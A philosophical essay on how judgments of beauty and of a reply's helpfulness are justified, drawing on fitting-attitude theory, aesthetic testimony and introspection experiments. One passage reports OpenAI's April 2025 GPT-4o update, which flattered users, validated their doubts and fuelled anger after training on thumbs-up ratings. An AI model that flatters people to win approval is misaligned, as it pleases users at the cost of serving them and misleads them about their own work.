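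Hume's standard of taste can be read in a similar way, depending on how we describe his good critics. King's *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory* separates theories on which a beautiful thing *tends to produce* a response from theories on which it *merits* one. Suppose people appreciate an artwork more because it flatters them. If beauty were just a tendency to win appreciation in ordinary conditions, the flattery would make the work better, which is hard to believe. On a fitting-attitude account, the extra appreciation doesn't count unless the work deserves it. D'Arms and Jacobson make the same point about shame in *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023). To be shameful is to make shame fitting, whether or not a given person is disposed to feel it.

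One objection is that the account gets things backwards, since we seem to admire things because they are good. A. C. Ewing, who defended the account in 1947, replied that the reasons to admire something are its ordinary, factual features. On his view, Greenberg would have had to justify his opinion of *Broadway Boogie Woogie* by citing its rhythm and its grid, and saying that the picture also had a certain amount of goodness would have added nothing. That seems a fair description of how critics argue. However, Ewing's reply doesn't settle which features are relevant, which is why bribes are a problem for the account.

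### Demons, bribes and touchy friends

In 2000 Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson described a friend who is rich, generous and touchy. If he suspects you of envying his possessions, he will stop sharing them. That is a good reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions any less enviable. D'Arms and Jacobson think moral reasons can be just as irrelevant to whether something is enviable or funny. It may be wrong to laugh at a cruel joke, but they think it is a mistake to conclude from this that the joke isn't funny. They call this mistake the *moralistic fallacy*. Yao argues that some moral assessments of emotions don't commit it.

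In *The Strike of the Demon*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004) concentrate on reasons for an attitude. They borrow an example from Roger Crisp, in which a demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a saucer of mud. The threat gives you an excellent reason to prefer the mud, but the mud is still worthless. If a thing's value consisted simply in there being reasons to favour it, the demon could make anything valuable with a threat.

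The same problem arises without demons. Hedonists think that only pleasure is valuable for its own sake. But people who pursue only pleasure tend to get less of it, so hedonists have reason to care about knowledge for its own sake too. The simplest fitting-attitude account would then imply that knowledge is valuable for its own sake and that hedonism is false. Hedonism may well be false, but a definition of value shouldn't be enough to refute it.

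One remedy is to count only reasons that come from the object, which Derek Parfit distinguished from reasons that come from the attitude, such as the advantages of having it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this distinction is too easy to get round, since we can restate the demon's threat as a fact about the mud, namely that preferring it would save you from pain. They suggest instead that the right kind of reason must play two roles, both justifying the attitude and being what the object is favoured *for*. This deals with the mud, because you must like the mud itself, not its power to save you. But suppose the demon orders you to admire him for his determination to punish anyone who doesn't. His determination then plays both roles, and he still isn't admirable. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen end by doubting whether the problem has a general solution.

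Pamela Hieronymi's *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005) traces the problem of the wrong kind of reason to the usual definition of a reason as something that counts in favour of an attitude. She proposes that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. Suppose a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that a butler committed a murder. You are a terrible liar, so it would help to believe what you say. The butler also wanted revenge on the victim. His motive bears on whether he did it, while the threat bears on whether it would be good to believe that he did. If the evidence convinces you, you thereby believe he is guilty, but if the threat convinces you, you believe only that it would be useful to think so and may still think him innocent.

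On Hieronymi's account, the right kind of reason for an attitude bears on the question we settle in forming that attitude. A payment for admiring a painting bears on whether admiring it would pay, but we don't settle that question when we come to admire the painting. She concedes that the relevant question is much less obvious for admiration than for belief. Gertken and Kiesewetter observe in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons* that philosophers have since extended the distinction to other debates. One of these is about whether anything except evidence can be a reason to believe something.

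A reason of the right kind can still be a bad reason. The juror who thought Mr. Mansour guilty because he looked suspicious believed that his looks bore on whether he did it. On Hieronymi's account, her reason was therefore of the right kind, though poor. Similarly, the evaluator who preferred Reply A to the cover letter "because it is more concise" gave the right kind of reason for judging advice, even if brevity explains little of A's superiority. An evaluator who preferred A because a supervisor rewards people for choosing short replies would have a reason of the wrong kind, however large the reward.

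### Liking a film, and liking a mop

Gorodeisky and Marcus apply the fitting-attitude idea to the judgment itself. They think that to judge a film excellent, in the ordinary sense, is to like it in a way that presents it as worth liking. So they require the person to like the film because of the features that make it worth liking. A man who enjoys *North by Northwest* because Cary Grant reminds him of a teacher does not meet this requirement, even though his pleasure is real and nobody has bribed him.

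Gorodeisky and Marcus compare his pleasure to that of someone who likes having sleet blown into her eyes because it reminds her of happy days in Pittsburgh. She doesn't suppose that people who dislike sleet are missing anything. But someone who admires the acting and direction of *North by Northwest* thinks that a viewer who gets nothing from them has missed something. They add that the admirer likes the whole film because she likes parts of it, and that what counts as a good part depends on the whole. For example, the intense method acting of an Elia Kazan drama would ruin a Hitchcock comedy thriller.

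A well-designed mop is a harder case, because its design may merit approval from anyone who cleans floors, for reasons that have nothing to do with personal memories. But Gorodeisky and Marcus say the mopper likes the design because it makes a job easier, while aesthetic appreciation doesn't depend on an object's suitability for some further purpose. Likewise, if you are delighted with a *Star Wars* figurine because its head is the perfect shape for cleaning pipes, your delight isn't aesthetic.

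The line is less sharp than these examples suggest. A designer who doesn't need a mop can still admire how neatly one wrings itself out, much as a mathematician admires a short proof. She has to know what the mop is for to see why the design is neat, but she doesn't like it for the work it would save her. So perhaps understanding an object's use can be part of finding it beautiful, even if its usefulness can't be the reason for our pleasure.

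King raises a related difficulty about art that gives us insight. A novel may be good partly because it helps its readers understand their own families. But then the reason to appreciate it seems to be that readers benefit from doing so, which is very similar to the reason to admire someone who pays admirers. King concludes that fitting-attitude theories have trouble explaining why insight is a merit. One difference is that someone could offer payment for appreciating any novel, whereas the insight comes from attending to what is in this one. That is a reason to treat insight as a merit of the novel, although it doesn't settle how to classify every benefit of reading.

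Gorodeisky (2021) suggests in *Must Reasons be Either Theoretical or Practical?* that a liking can have a justification. When a friend dislikes a new film, we ask why and expect to hear about its faults, but we don't ask in this sense why a friend has a headache. She also thinks Cross is mistaken to treat critics' reasons mainly as reasons for doing something. It would be odd to say that a film's beauty gives us reason to watch it but none to appreciate it. On her view, persuading readers to buy tickets, or even to believe that the film is good, does not achieve a critic's main aim.

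### Learning from other people that something is good

If a justified verdict about a film rests on one's own liking, it is unclear what to do when the experts disagree. Gorodeisky and Marcus state the puzzle, which they trace to Kant, as two principles:

- Autonomy: neither universal disagreement nor the word of an expert is an adequate ground for making an aesthetic judgment oneself.
- Doubt: either of them can justify a person in doubting a judgment already made.

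Each principle is plausible, but they are hard to combine. Suppose I think the bird on my feeder is a downy woodpecker, and an ornithologist tells me it is a hairy woodpecker. I should doubt my opinion, and if she is good enough, I should adopt hers. It seems that if some reasons justify doubt, more of the same should justify changing my mind. Yet if a film bores me and every critic I respect admires it, I may suspect that I have missed something, but I can't sincerely call it wonderful on their word.

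Relativists and expressivists about taste can each explain only part of why other people's disagreement can make me doubt my verdict, yet I can't simply adopt theirs. A relativist can say that the critics' tastes may differ from mine, so their verdicts need not be true for me. But Gorodeisky and Marcus reply that I still couldn't adopt the verdict of people I knew shared my taste, and that critics with a different taste can make me doubt my own. An expressivist can say that other people's praise doesn't give me the feeling that "wonderful" expresses. But the fact that others feel differently doesn't show that my feeling is the mistaken one.

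Their own solution separates an aesthetic judgment, which is a feeling, from an aesthetic belief, which is an ordinary belief about how good something is. They illustrate it with critics' and readers' lists of the year's ten best films. Suppose someone found *Timbuktu* boring but is sure it is great because the *New York Times* critic Manohla Dargis says so. She does nothing wrong by believing this, or by leaving the film off her list. But if she lists it on Dargis's authority, we would throw out her ballot, as we would if she had chosen films by throwing darts at a cinema listing. We would reluctantly accept the ballot of a man who sincerely relishes the horror film *The Human Centipede*, because he has made a judgment, even if a terrible one.

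On this account, experts can change my belief directly but can only give me reason to doubt my judgment. Gorodeisky and Marcus compare a frightened airline passenger who screams that everyone will die, even though he knows that turbulence can't bring the plane down. His knowledge gives him reason to distrust his fear but doesn't remove it. Similarly, the bored viewer may come to believe the critics that the film is good, and then watch it again to look for what they saw.

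Robert Hopkins objects that this keeps Autonomy only in name. If I may believe that the film is great because others say so, I have something almost as good as the judgment I supposedly couldn't make. Gorodeisky and Marcus answer that we mark the difference between the belief and the judgment in ordinary speech. Someone who hasn't seen the film can naturally say "It *must* be a great film, since it's on your list", but "it's a great film" usually implies that the speaker has seen it. This suggests that there are two states of mind, but it doesn't show that only the feeling should be called a judgment.

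Many philosophers treat the judgment that something is beautiful as a belief and ask whether testimony can justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) calls those who say no *pessimists* and those who say yes *optimists*. They disagree about *pure* testimony, where someone says that a painting is beautiful without giving reasons. Richard Wollheim expressed the pessimists' view in his Acquaintance Principle, which requires judgments of aesthetic value to be based on first-hand experience of the thing judged. Some pessimists argue that nobody can understand the claim that a thing is beautiful without experiencing its particular beauty. Malcolm Budd replies for the optimists that we can understand "it is green" without having seen the thing's exact shade.

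Optimists can also explain why we hesitate to rely on testimony about art without treating that testimony as a special case. Aaron Meskin thinks people who tell us about art are unusually likely to be poorly informed, or to be insincere out of snobbery. It is also hard to check who is reliable. If I agree with a critic about every film we have both seen, I learn that she shares my taste, but not that our taste is good. Neither point rules out learning about quality from a trustworthy critic, and choosing films by their reviews would make little sense if we never learned anything about quality that way.

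The optimists seem right about belief, but C. Thi Nguyen's defence of autonomy helps to explain why this may not satisfy us. He thinks we value forming aesthetic judgments more than having correct ones, so deferring to an expert is like taking a taxi to the end of a marathon. Even if deferring is sometimes sensible, Dargis's admiration is a reason to believe that the film is good, but it doesn't make the film good. If I borrow her reasons and repeat that the photography is superb without having seen the film, I may cite a real merit, but my confidence in it still comes from her authority.

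### Good advice and good toasters

A reader can rely on a consumer magazine's tests to learn that a mop is good without ever using it, because what matters is how well the mop cleans. Advice is more like a mop than a film in this respect. The applicant who asks for comments on a cover letter could reasonably take a careers adviser's word that Reply A is more helpful.

Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), gives a logical explanation of why purposes matter so much here. Calling something a red car says two separate things, that it is red and that it is a car. If one person sees from a distance that an object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know it is a red car. But two people couldn't find out that something is a good car by pooling the information that it is good and that it is a car. Geach calls "red" a *predicative* adjective and "good"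 an *attributive* one. He thinks nothing is simply good or bad, only a good or bad thing of some sort. Caesar's murder, for example, was a bad thing to happen to a living creature but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *On Goodness and Normativity*, uses Geach's distinction against the idea that good people, good tennis players and good toasters all share a property of goodness. A red toaster given as a wedding present is a red wedding present, but a good toaster may be a poor wedding present, particularly if the couple already have toasters. In *Normativity* (2008), Thomson adds that for some kinds of thing, what the thing is determines the standard for a good one. To know what a toaster is, we have to know that it is for making toast, and from that we can work out much of what makes a toaster good. We can't work out what a good pebble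 would be from knowing what a pebble is, although a pebble can be good for skimming across a pond.

"Reply" is more like "pebble" than "toaster", because people reply to each other for all sorts of purposes. The standard here therefore comes from the applicant's request. She wants comments on a letter meant to persuade a particular company to interview her, so it matters a great deal that A catches the wrong company name. How much brevity matters depends on her circumstances. If the deadline is ten minutes away, she needs a short list of corrections, but if she has a week and wants to learn how to write such letters, a longer reply that explained the corrections would be better than A. If she had already sent the letter and only wanted encouragement before an interview, B's five paragraphs of praise might be the better reply.

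Walton argues that we have to judge a work as the right kind of thing. The same is true of a reply, but its kind depends mostly on the person who asked for it rather than the person who wrote it. If an applicant asked for corrections, an adviser can't defend an encouraging note by saying that they meant to encourage.

Geach's view that nothing is simply good or bad is more doubtful. A nuclear missile may be an excellent missile, but someone can still sensibly call it a bad thing. A reply that helps a fraudster forge a convincing reference is good help with forgery, but that doesn't show that anyone should have given it. To judge helpfulness, we need only the weaker claim that a purpose settles which features count as helping, which leaves open whether the purpose is worth helping with.

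### What the user wants, what pleases the user and what serves the user

The applicant's purpose can also be hard to identify. She may *want* only a spelling check, because she thinks the letter needs nothing else. Praise would *please* her, but learning that the letter names the wrong company would *serve* her best. Someone might call a reply helpful "because it gave her what she asked for", "because she loved it" or "because it got her the interview". These are three different reasons, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

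In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defines a good thing in three stages. A thing is a good one of its kind if it has the properties it is rational to want in such things, given their use. It is good *for a particular person* if it has the properties it is rational for her to want, given her circumstances, abilities and plans. The third stage requires that her plans be rational too. The wrong company name is an easy case because the applicant plans to get an interview and would want to know about the mistake if she suspected it. The adviser can mention it without questioning her goals.

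It is harder to say what would serve her when she and the adviser disagree. She may want to boast in the letter because she thinks employers like it, in which case evidence about employers could show that she is wrong. But if she wants to boast because she would rather lose the job than seem modest, that evidence is irrelevant to her preference. An adviser who toned down the letter anyway would be serving their own idea of a good career, not hers. So we can support the claim "it serves her better" with evidence as long as we take her goals as given, but the claim becomes much more contentious once we start to correct those goals.

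An AI model can please people without serving them well, as OpenAI's ChatGPT showed in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were then using in ChatGPT. By the company's own account, the updated model went too far in pleasing people. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

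OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting flattery, and it noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Results on its standard tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery, and it released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

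King's flattering artwork closely parallels OpenAI's flattering answers. If helpfulness were just a tendency to earn a thumbs-up, the more flattering answers would have been more helpful, and OpenAI would have had nothing to correct. The company still saw some value in users' ratings, and said that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. An applicant is a good judge of whether a reply answered her question, but a poorer judge of whether it served her, particularly if she rates it before sending the letter. She may give B a thumbs-up for its warmth, then change her mind when her opening line names the wrong company and the right one doesn't reply.

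Warmth still matters to some extent. An applicant who is too discouraged to finish the letter may need praise, and then B's encouragement is a reason in its favour. Pleasing a person can be part of helping her, or a means to it. When someone says that a reply is better because the user liked it, we have to ask how liking it helped her, unless the purpose was to please her.

### When is a reply condescending?

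People often fault a reply's tone by calling it cold, pompous or condescending. These are thick terms, like the critic's "graceful" and "garish". King finds similar words in judgments of food, where "bland" and "cloying" are thicker than "delicious" because they give some idea of what the food is like. We can check the information a thick term carries. If someone calls a reply condescending but it treats the applicant as an equal throughout, the complaint is false.

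Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that some evaluations follow from facts, using the word "rude" as her example. She proposed that behaviour is rude when it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. On her account, calling behaviour rude is a criticism, but people can't call just anything rude. Someone who accepts that an act meets the description can't deny that it was rude merely because he doesn't mind such acts.

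Roughly speaking, a speaker is condescending when they treat the listener as less capable or less important than the listener is. Suppose a reply begins "Well done for having a go!" and explains that a cover letter is a letter sent with a job application. If the applicant has twenty years' experience as an editor, and said so in her request, both remarks underrate her. If she is sixteen and has asked what a cover letter is, she needs the explanation. An evaluator therefore can't assess the tone without knowing whom the reply addresses.

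But no list of such signs is enough to identify condescension. A pilot's checklist covers things pilots already know, and it isn't condescending. A colleague who says "I'm impressed you managed it" may explain nothing and still be condescending. To tell these cases apart, we have to imagine being the person addressed and ask what the words imply about her. John McDowell argued in 1981 that someone who couldn't see the point of an evaluative word, at least in imagination, wouldn't know how to apply it to new cases, because the cases may have nothing in common that an outsider could see. R. M. Hare thought that we can always divide such a word into a description and an attitude. If he is right, a person with no sense of tone could in principle learn the description and find every condescending reply. McDowell's view better fits our skill with these words, since people recognise condescension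 far more readily than they can define it. That doesn't prove that no definition exists, just as Sibley's examples didn't prove it for "delicate".

Whether the reply was condescending depends on whether resentment would be *fitting*, not on whether the applicant feels insulted. People can take offence at a plain correction, and they can fail to notice a real slight because they have a low opinion of themselves. Some reasons bear on whether resentment is fitting, and others are of the wrong kind. The adviser gave up an evening to help without pay, which may be a good reason not to resent the reply. But it doesn't show that the reply wasn't condescending, just as the touchy friend's threat didn't show that his possessions weren't enviable. The adviser's good intentions are not much of a defence either, because people who condescend often mean well.

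Two evaluators can also agree on every descriptive detail of a reply and choose different thick terms for it. Reply B praises the applicant for five paragraphs and doesn't mention that she got a company's name wrong. One evaluator calls it warm, and another calls it condescending because it treats an adult as too fragile to hear about her mistake. They can make some progress by asking whether she wanted criticism and whether the adviser would have told a friend of equal standing about the same mistake. If they still disagree, they may give different weight to kindness and frankness. Someone may also reject a thick term altogether, as Oscar Wilde did at his trial in 1895 when he was asked whether a story was blasphemous and answered that the word was not one of his.

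### Checking the three kinds of reason

Suppose three evaluators prefer A to B, one because A will help the applicant more, another because A is less condescending, and a third because A is more gracefully written.

The reason about helpfulness is the easiest to check. We can ask the applicant what she is trying to do and look up the company's name. With enough letters, we could even send half of them out with the wrong name and compare how many interview invitations each half receives. Nobody has to enjoy reading A to make these checks, and whoever makes them can tell everyone else the result. One letter proves little, since an excellent application may fail because the company has already chosen somebody, but this is ordinary uncertainty that more evidence reduces.

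To test the charge that B is condescending, we can check which phrases B uses and what the applicant had said about herself. That may be enough to refute the charge. To confirm it, we need people who can read B from her position, preferably several, including some with experience like hers. If nearly all of them wince at the same sentence, that is good evidence that the sentence is condescending, though they may share a prejudice about how advisers should talk. If they report this to someone who can't judge tone, that person will also have good grounds to believe that B is condescending.

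For gracefulness, we can check that A has three plain sentences, and we can rewrite them to see whether the third evaluator stops liking them. That would show which features made the evaluator like A. Each reader has to read A to judge whether those features make it worth liking. Other readers' disagreement is a reason to read it again, and perhaps to believe that the evaluator is wrong, but on Gorodeisky and Marcus's account it can't give anyone the judgment that A is graceful. Irrelevant influences are also hardest to exclude here. A reader may like A because it came first or because it is short, and experience this as liking its style. Both cues can also sway an AI evaluator.

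Helpfulness is sometimes harder to check than beauty. Nearly everyone who reads a clumsy sentence aloud will hear that it is clumsy. But if an adviser had told the applicant to give up looking for office jobs and train as a teacher, it might still be unclear ten years later whether this was good advice, because teaching would have changed what she wanted.

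## Must the stated reason be the one that moved the judge?

Suppose a reader prefers Reply A because it came first on the page, but sincerely says he prefers it for its plain sentences. His justification fails only the condition of operation, which requires the stated reason to be the one that moved him. Whether that matters depends partly on what it means for a reason to move someone, which philosophers dispute, and partly on how often people are wrong about their own reasons, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s.

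### Holding a belief for a reason

Epistemologists call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the *basing relation*. The most common accounts of it are causal. Some require the reason to sustain the belief, as a rope holds up a hanging plant, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's comparison. Others require only that the reason produced the belief. Most people have forgotten how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, so whatever first convinced them produced the belief but can't be sustaining it now. Similarly, someone who loved a novel at twenty may defend it at fifty with reasons she has worked out since. If a reason only has to sustain a verdict, these may now be her reasons, even though they had nothing to do with why she first loved the book.

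Something can cause a belief without being the reason for it. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his evidence for it. The same can happen with judgments of quality. Suppose reply A is short, which puts a hurried evaluator in a good mood, and the mood makes her like whatever she is reading. A's brevity caused her to prefer A, but it wasn't her reason for preferring it.

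Causal theorists have tried several repairs. Ru Ye requires that the reason cause the belief because the person takes it to support the belief. That excludes the cheerful evaluator and the man with the tea, who doesn't think that seeing Sylvia is evidence about his leg. Turri requires that the reason, in causing the belief, bring out one of the person's habits of thought, such as a habit of drawing a certain kind of inference. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, which excludes the tea case but oddly implies that someone who reaches a conclusion in several steps bases it only on the last step.

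Keith Lehrer's case of the superstitious lawyer, published in 1971, is an objection to causal accounts in general. All the evidence indicates that the lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and he comes to believe that the client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the same thing, and he sees that it is sound. But the crimes are so horrible, and he wants so much to believe that the police have found the killer of all eight victims, that the proof alone could never have convinced him. He believes in his client's innocence only because of the cards. Lehrer thinks the proof nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge that his client is innocent. If so, a reason can justify a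 belief without causing it.

When Alvin Goldman clearly imagines that the lawyer believes in his client's innocence solely because of the cards, he finds it wrong to say that the lawyer knows the client is innocent, or even that the lawyer's belief is justified. Marshall Swain tried to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer while keeping something close to a causal account. On Swain's theory, a belief is also based on a reason that *would* have caused it if the actual cause had been missing and the person had still held the belief. Without the cards, the lawyer could have believed in his client's innocence only if he had lost his desire to think the client guilty, and then the proof would have convinced him. Joseph Tolliver replied with the example of a physics student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from that. If she had lacked the measurement but still held both beliefs,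 her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. So Swain's theory wrongly implies that she bases her belief about the length on the period she calculated from it.

Some philosophers drop the causal condition. On *doxastic* accounts, a belief rests on a reason if the person believes the reason is a good one, so the lawyer's belief rests on the proof. This seems to make basing too easy. Suppose Ezekiel, a cult member, believes whatever his leader tells him. The leader says that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. That doesn't make his belief that it is raining rest on his belief in God. Keith Korcz allows a belief to rest on a reason either causally or through a belief about the reason, but he requires that the belief about the reason come from the things it is about, not from a cult leader's word. Bondy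 (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists another kind of account, which appeals to what people would say in defence of their beliefs if asked for their reasons.

The lawyer has a justification that he can properly offer to others. A court should acquit on his proof, whatever it thinks of the cards. But if he told the court that the proof had convinced him, that would be false. He would still believe his client was innocent if someone found an error in the proof.

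### Changing the feature that the judge cites

The hole in the proof suggests a way to test a stated reason. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the idea behind this test in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a book about moral responsibility. They argue that a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it was responsive to reasons. Such a process needs *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the capacity to turn them into choices.

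Fischer and Ravizza require a stronger capacity to recognize reasons (receptivity) than to act on them (reactivity). In one of their examples, a woman goes to a basketball game although she has a deadline, but would stay home if the ticket cost a thousand dollars. That is enough reactivity, since it shows that she can act on a reason not to go. Her receptivity has to follow an intelligible pattern. If she thought a thousand dollars was too much but saw nothing wrong with two thousand, we would doubt that she understood prices as reasons.

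A judge of advice is receptive if she would recognise that a missed error counts against a reply, and reactive if recognising it could change her verdict. An evaluator who agrees that B missed something serious, but would prefer B whatever it had missed, is receptive without being reactive. Both terms describe a whole way of judging. To test whether a single verdict depended on one feature, we can change the feature the judge cited, keep everything else the same, and see whether the verdict changes. If the evaluator says she prefers A "because it is more concise", we can pad A with harmless sentences until it is as long as B and ask her to judge the pair afresh. McCain's account of basing uses the same idea. He holds, roughly, that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way.

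The test misleads when either of two reasons would be enough on its own. In *Reasoned and Unreasoned Judgment*, Cavedon-Taylor argues that a single aesthetic judgment can rest on feeling and inference at once. He imagines Ella, an accomplished cellist, who looks at the score of an unfamiliar piece in a minor key with a very slow tempo. She has always found such pieces sombre, so she infers that this one is too. If she then hears it and it sounds sombre, her judgment rests on both inference and feeling, and it would survive the loss of either.

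The remedy is to change the features together as well as separately. In the table below, an evaluator compares B with four versions of A. She chooses B unless something she cares about favours A.

| What moves the evaluator | A is short and catches the error | A is long and catches the error | A is short and misses the error | A is long and misses the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only brevity | A | B | A | B |
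| Only the caught error | A | A | B | B |
| Either one is enough | A | A | A | B |
| Both are needed | A | B | B | B |
| Only A's position on the page | A | A | A | A |

If an experimenter changed one feature at a time, an evaluator for whom either feature is enough would give the same results as one who picks whatever comes first. Their results differ only in the last column.

Even a complete set of comparisons shows only what a verdict depends on, and that can include things that aren't the judge's reasons. A joker would no longer think his remark worth making if his friends were replaced by strangers who don't speak the language, but his friends' understanding was an enabler, not his reason for making it. The cheerful evaluator's verdict would also change with A's length. It is also hard to change only one thing. Padding A may bury the correction in the middle of a paragraph, and Sibley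 thought that a slight change of colour could destroy a picture's delicacy. The change may also affect how the judge goes about judging. Someone who finds A longer than she expected may start reading for mistakes. Fischer and Ravizza guard against this by imagining that the reasons change while the process stays the same, but an experimenter can't stipulate that.

### Wittgenstein on explanations that people accept

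Ludwig Wittgenstein would have thought such experiments irrelevant. In his 1938 Cambridge lectures on aesthetics, which survive in his students' notes, he made fun of the idea that experimental psychology would one day explain our aesthetic judgments. Suppose someone wonders what is wrong with the design of a door. If a friend suggests that it is too low, he may look again and say that this is what was bothering him. For Wittgenstein, the right explanation of an aesthetic impression is the one that the person accepts, not a cause that we could find by recording how people react to doors.

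This fits much criticism. Suppose a statistician finds that a reader likes poems in proportion to how often they contain the letter L. The reader would learn something odd about himself, but not what is good in the poems, and he couldn't offer the letter to anyone else as a reason to admire them. A critic who gets him to hear how a line slows down gives him a reason he can use, even if nobody has tested whether the slowing made him like the poem.

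But people accept explanations too easily for acceptance to settle every question. The man who likes *North by Northwest* because Cary Grant reminds him of a teacher might agree with a friend who says that he likes it for the direction. If he would still like the film with clumsy direction but not with a different leading man, he has accepted a false explanation. A follower of Wittgenstein can answer that this is a fact about causes and that the friend was talking about the film. That is a fair answer if the question was what is good about the film, but the causes matter if the question was why *he* likes it. We can test for a cause even in the case of the door, by raising it and seeing whether the discomfort goes away. Wittgenstein therefore seems right about how we explain the merits of a work, but wrong if we extend his view to a judge's account of what moved her.

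### Stockings, detergent and a drowned child

The most influential experiments on people's accounts of themselves are in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In two of them, conducted in shops and presented as a consumer survey, passers-by said which of four garments was the best quality and why. In one, 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Both groups favored the garment on the far right, and with the stockings people chose it almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had made any difference.

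In another experiment, 81 male students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Across eight such tasks, learning the related pair doubled the frequency of the target answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When the experimenters raised the possibility, about a third agreed that the words had probably influenced them, but for some words, many more students reported an influence than the words could have influenced.

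Nisbett and Wilson also found people crediting features that had no effect. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the full scene, while others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, without a physical description of the baby, or without either. The cuts made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, and the average ratings differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. But 86% of those who had read about the crib said the passage increased the scene's impact. If so many readers had been right, the average would have risen, so opposite effects on different readers can't explain the result.

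Students who had read the scene without the two passages predicted almost exactly the effects that the other students reported. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own responses as an outsider would, by applying a common-sense theory of what usually causes such a response, rather than by observing what went on in their minds. Their explanations are therefore accurate when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise.

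A verdict can also produce the reasons people give for it. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and cold and intolerant in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version denied that disliking the teacher had affected how they rated these traits, and said that the traits had made them dislike him.

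Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their studies. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects'. The students may often have been right that something else mattered more than the feature under study. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The studies also don't show that people could never be accurate, for instance if someone had warned them to pay attention while deciding.

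### Did the shoppers give the wrong reason?

The stocking experiment is the best known of these studies, but it is a poor test of whether people know their reasons. The four pairs were identical, so no true remark about their quality could have justified preferring one. People may well invent a reason when the options are identical and a polite stranger is waiting for an answer, but it doesn't follow that they invent one when the options differ.

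In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks raise another objection, which they credit to earlier critics. Shoppers generally looked at the stockings one pair at a time from left to right. Suppose each shopper preferred the new pair if it was no worse than the one before. Because the stockings were identical, she would end up choosing the rightmost pair. She would be right to say that she chose by quality and to deny that she chose by position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, whose choice isn't unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

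If they are right, the shopper's reason did meet the condition of operation but failed the condition of truth, since her pair was no better than the others. But nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the stockings in this way, so the rule remains a plausible guess. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related complaint that researchers have faulted people for not knowing what *caused* their decision-making, when introspection could at most have revealed the decision-making itself.

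The defence has a drawback when other people rely on the verdict. Consider an evaluator who reads the second of two replies less carefully because she is tired, and so finds the first more useful. She decides by how useful each reply seems to her, and the order affects only how useful they seem. Her stated reason is sincere, and in Newell and Shanks's sense it is the one she acted on. Yet she would have praised the second reply if it had come first, and an applicant choosing between the replies on her advice would want to know that.

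Newell and Shanks also dispute the claim that people explain themselves no better than outsiders could. They report that later experiments have clearly found that people predict their own responses better than observers do. They also argue that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, a review of their 2023 book, summarises their case that much of the supposed evidence fails to replicate. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that such evidence is only as good as the questions experimenters ask, but think that Newell and Shanks understate its strength. They add that, given how the mind is organised, people's reports of how they decided are likely to differ from how they did decide. The dispute is still open, but it is mostly about how often unnoticed influences matter,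 and neither side needs to hold that people are always right or always wrong about their reasons.

### Giving reasons can change the verdict

Asking people for reasons may also interfere with the judgment they are supposed to explain. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students tasted five strawberry jams of varying quality that experts had already rated. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of the students who hadn't analysed the jams correlated fairly well with the experts' (0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement), compared with only 0.11 for those who had given reasons. These details come from the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from Newell and Shanks's book.

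Wilson and Schooler argue that people who look for reasons find ones that are easy to put into words, such as a jam being chunky or tart, and then give those features too much weight. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Those who analysed their reasons and those who rated every course on every attribute made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the other students' choices did.

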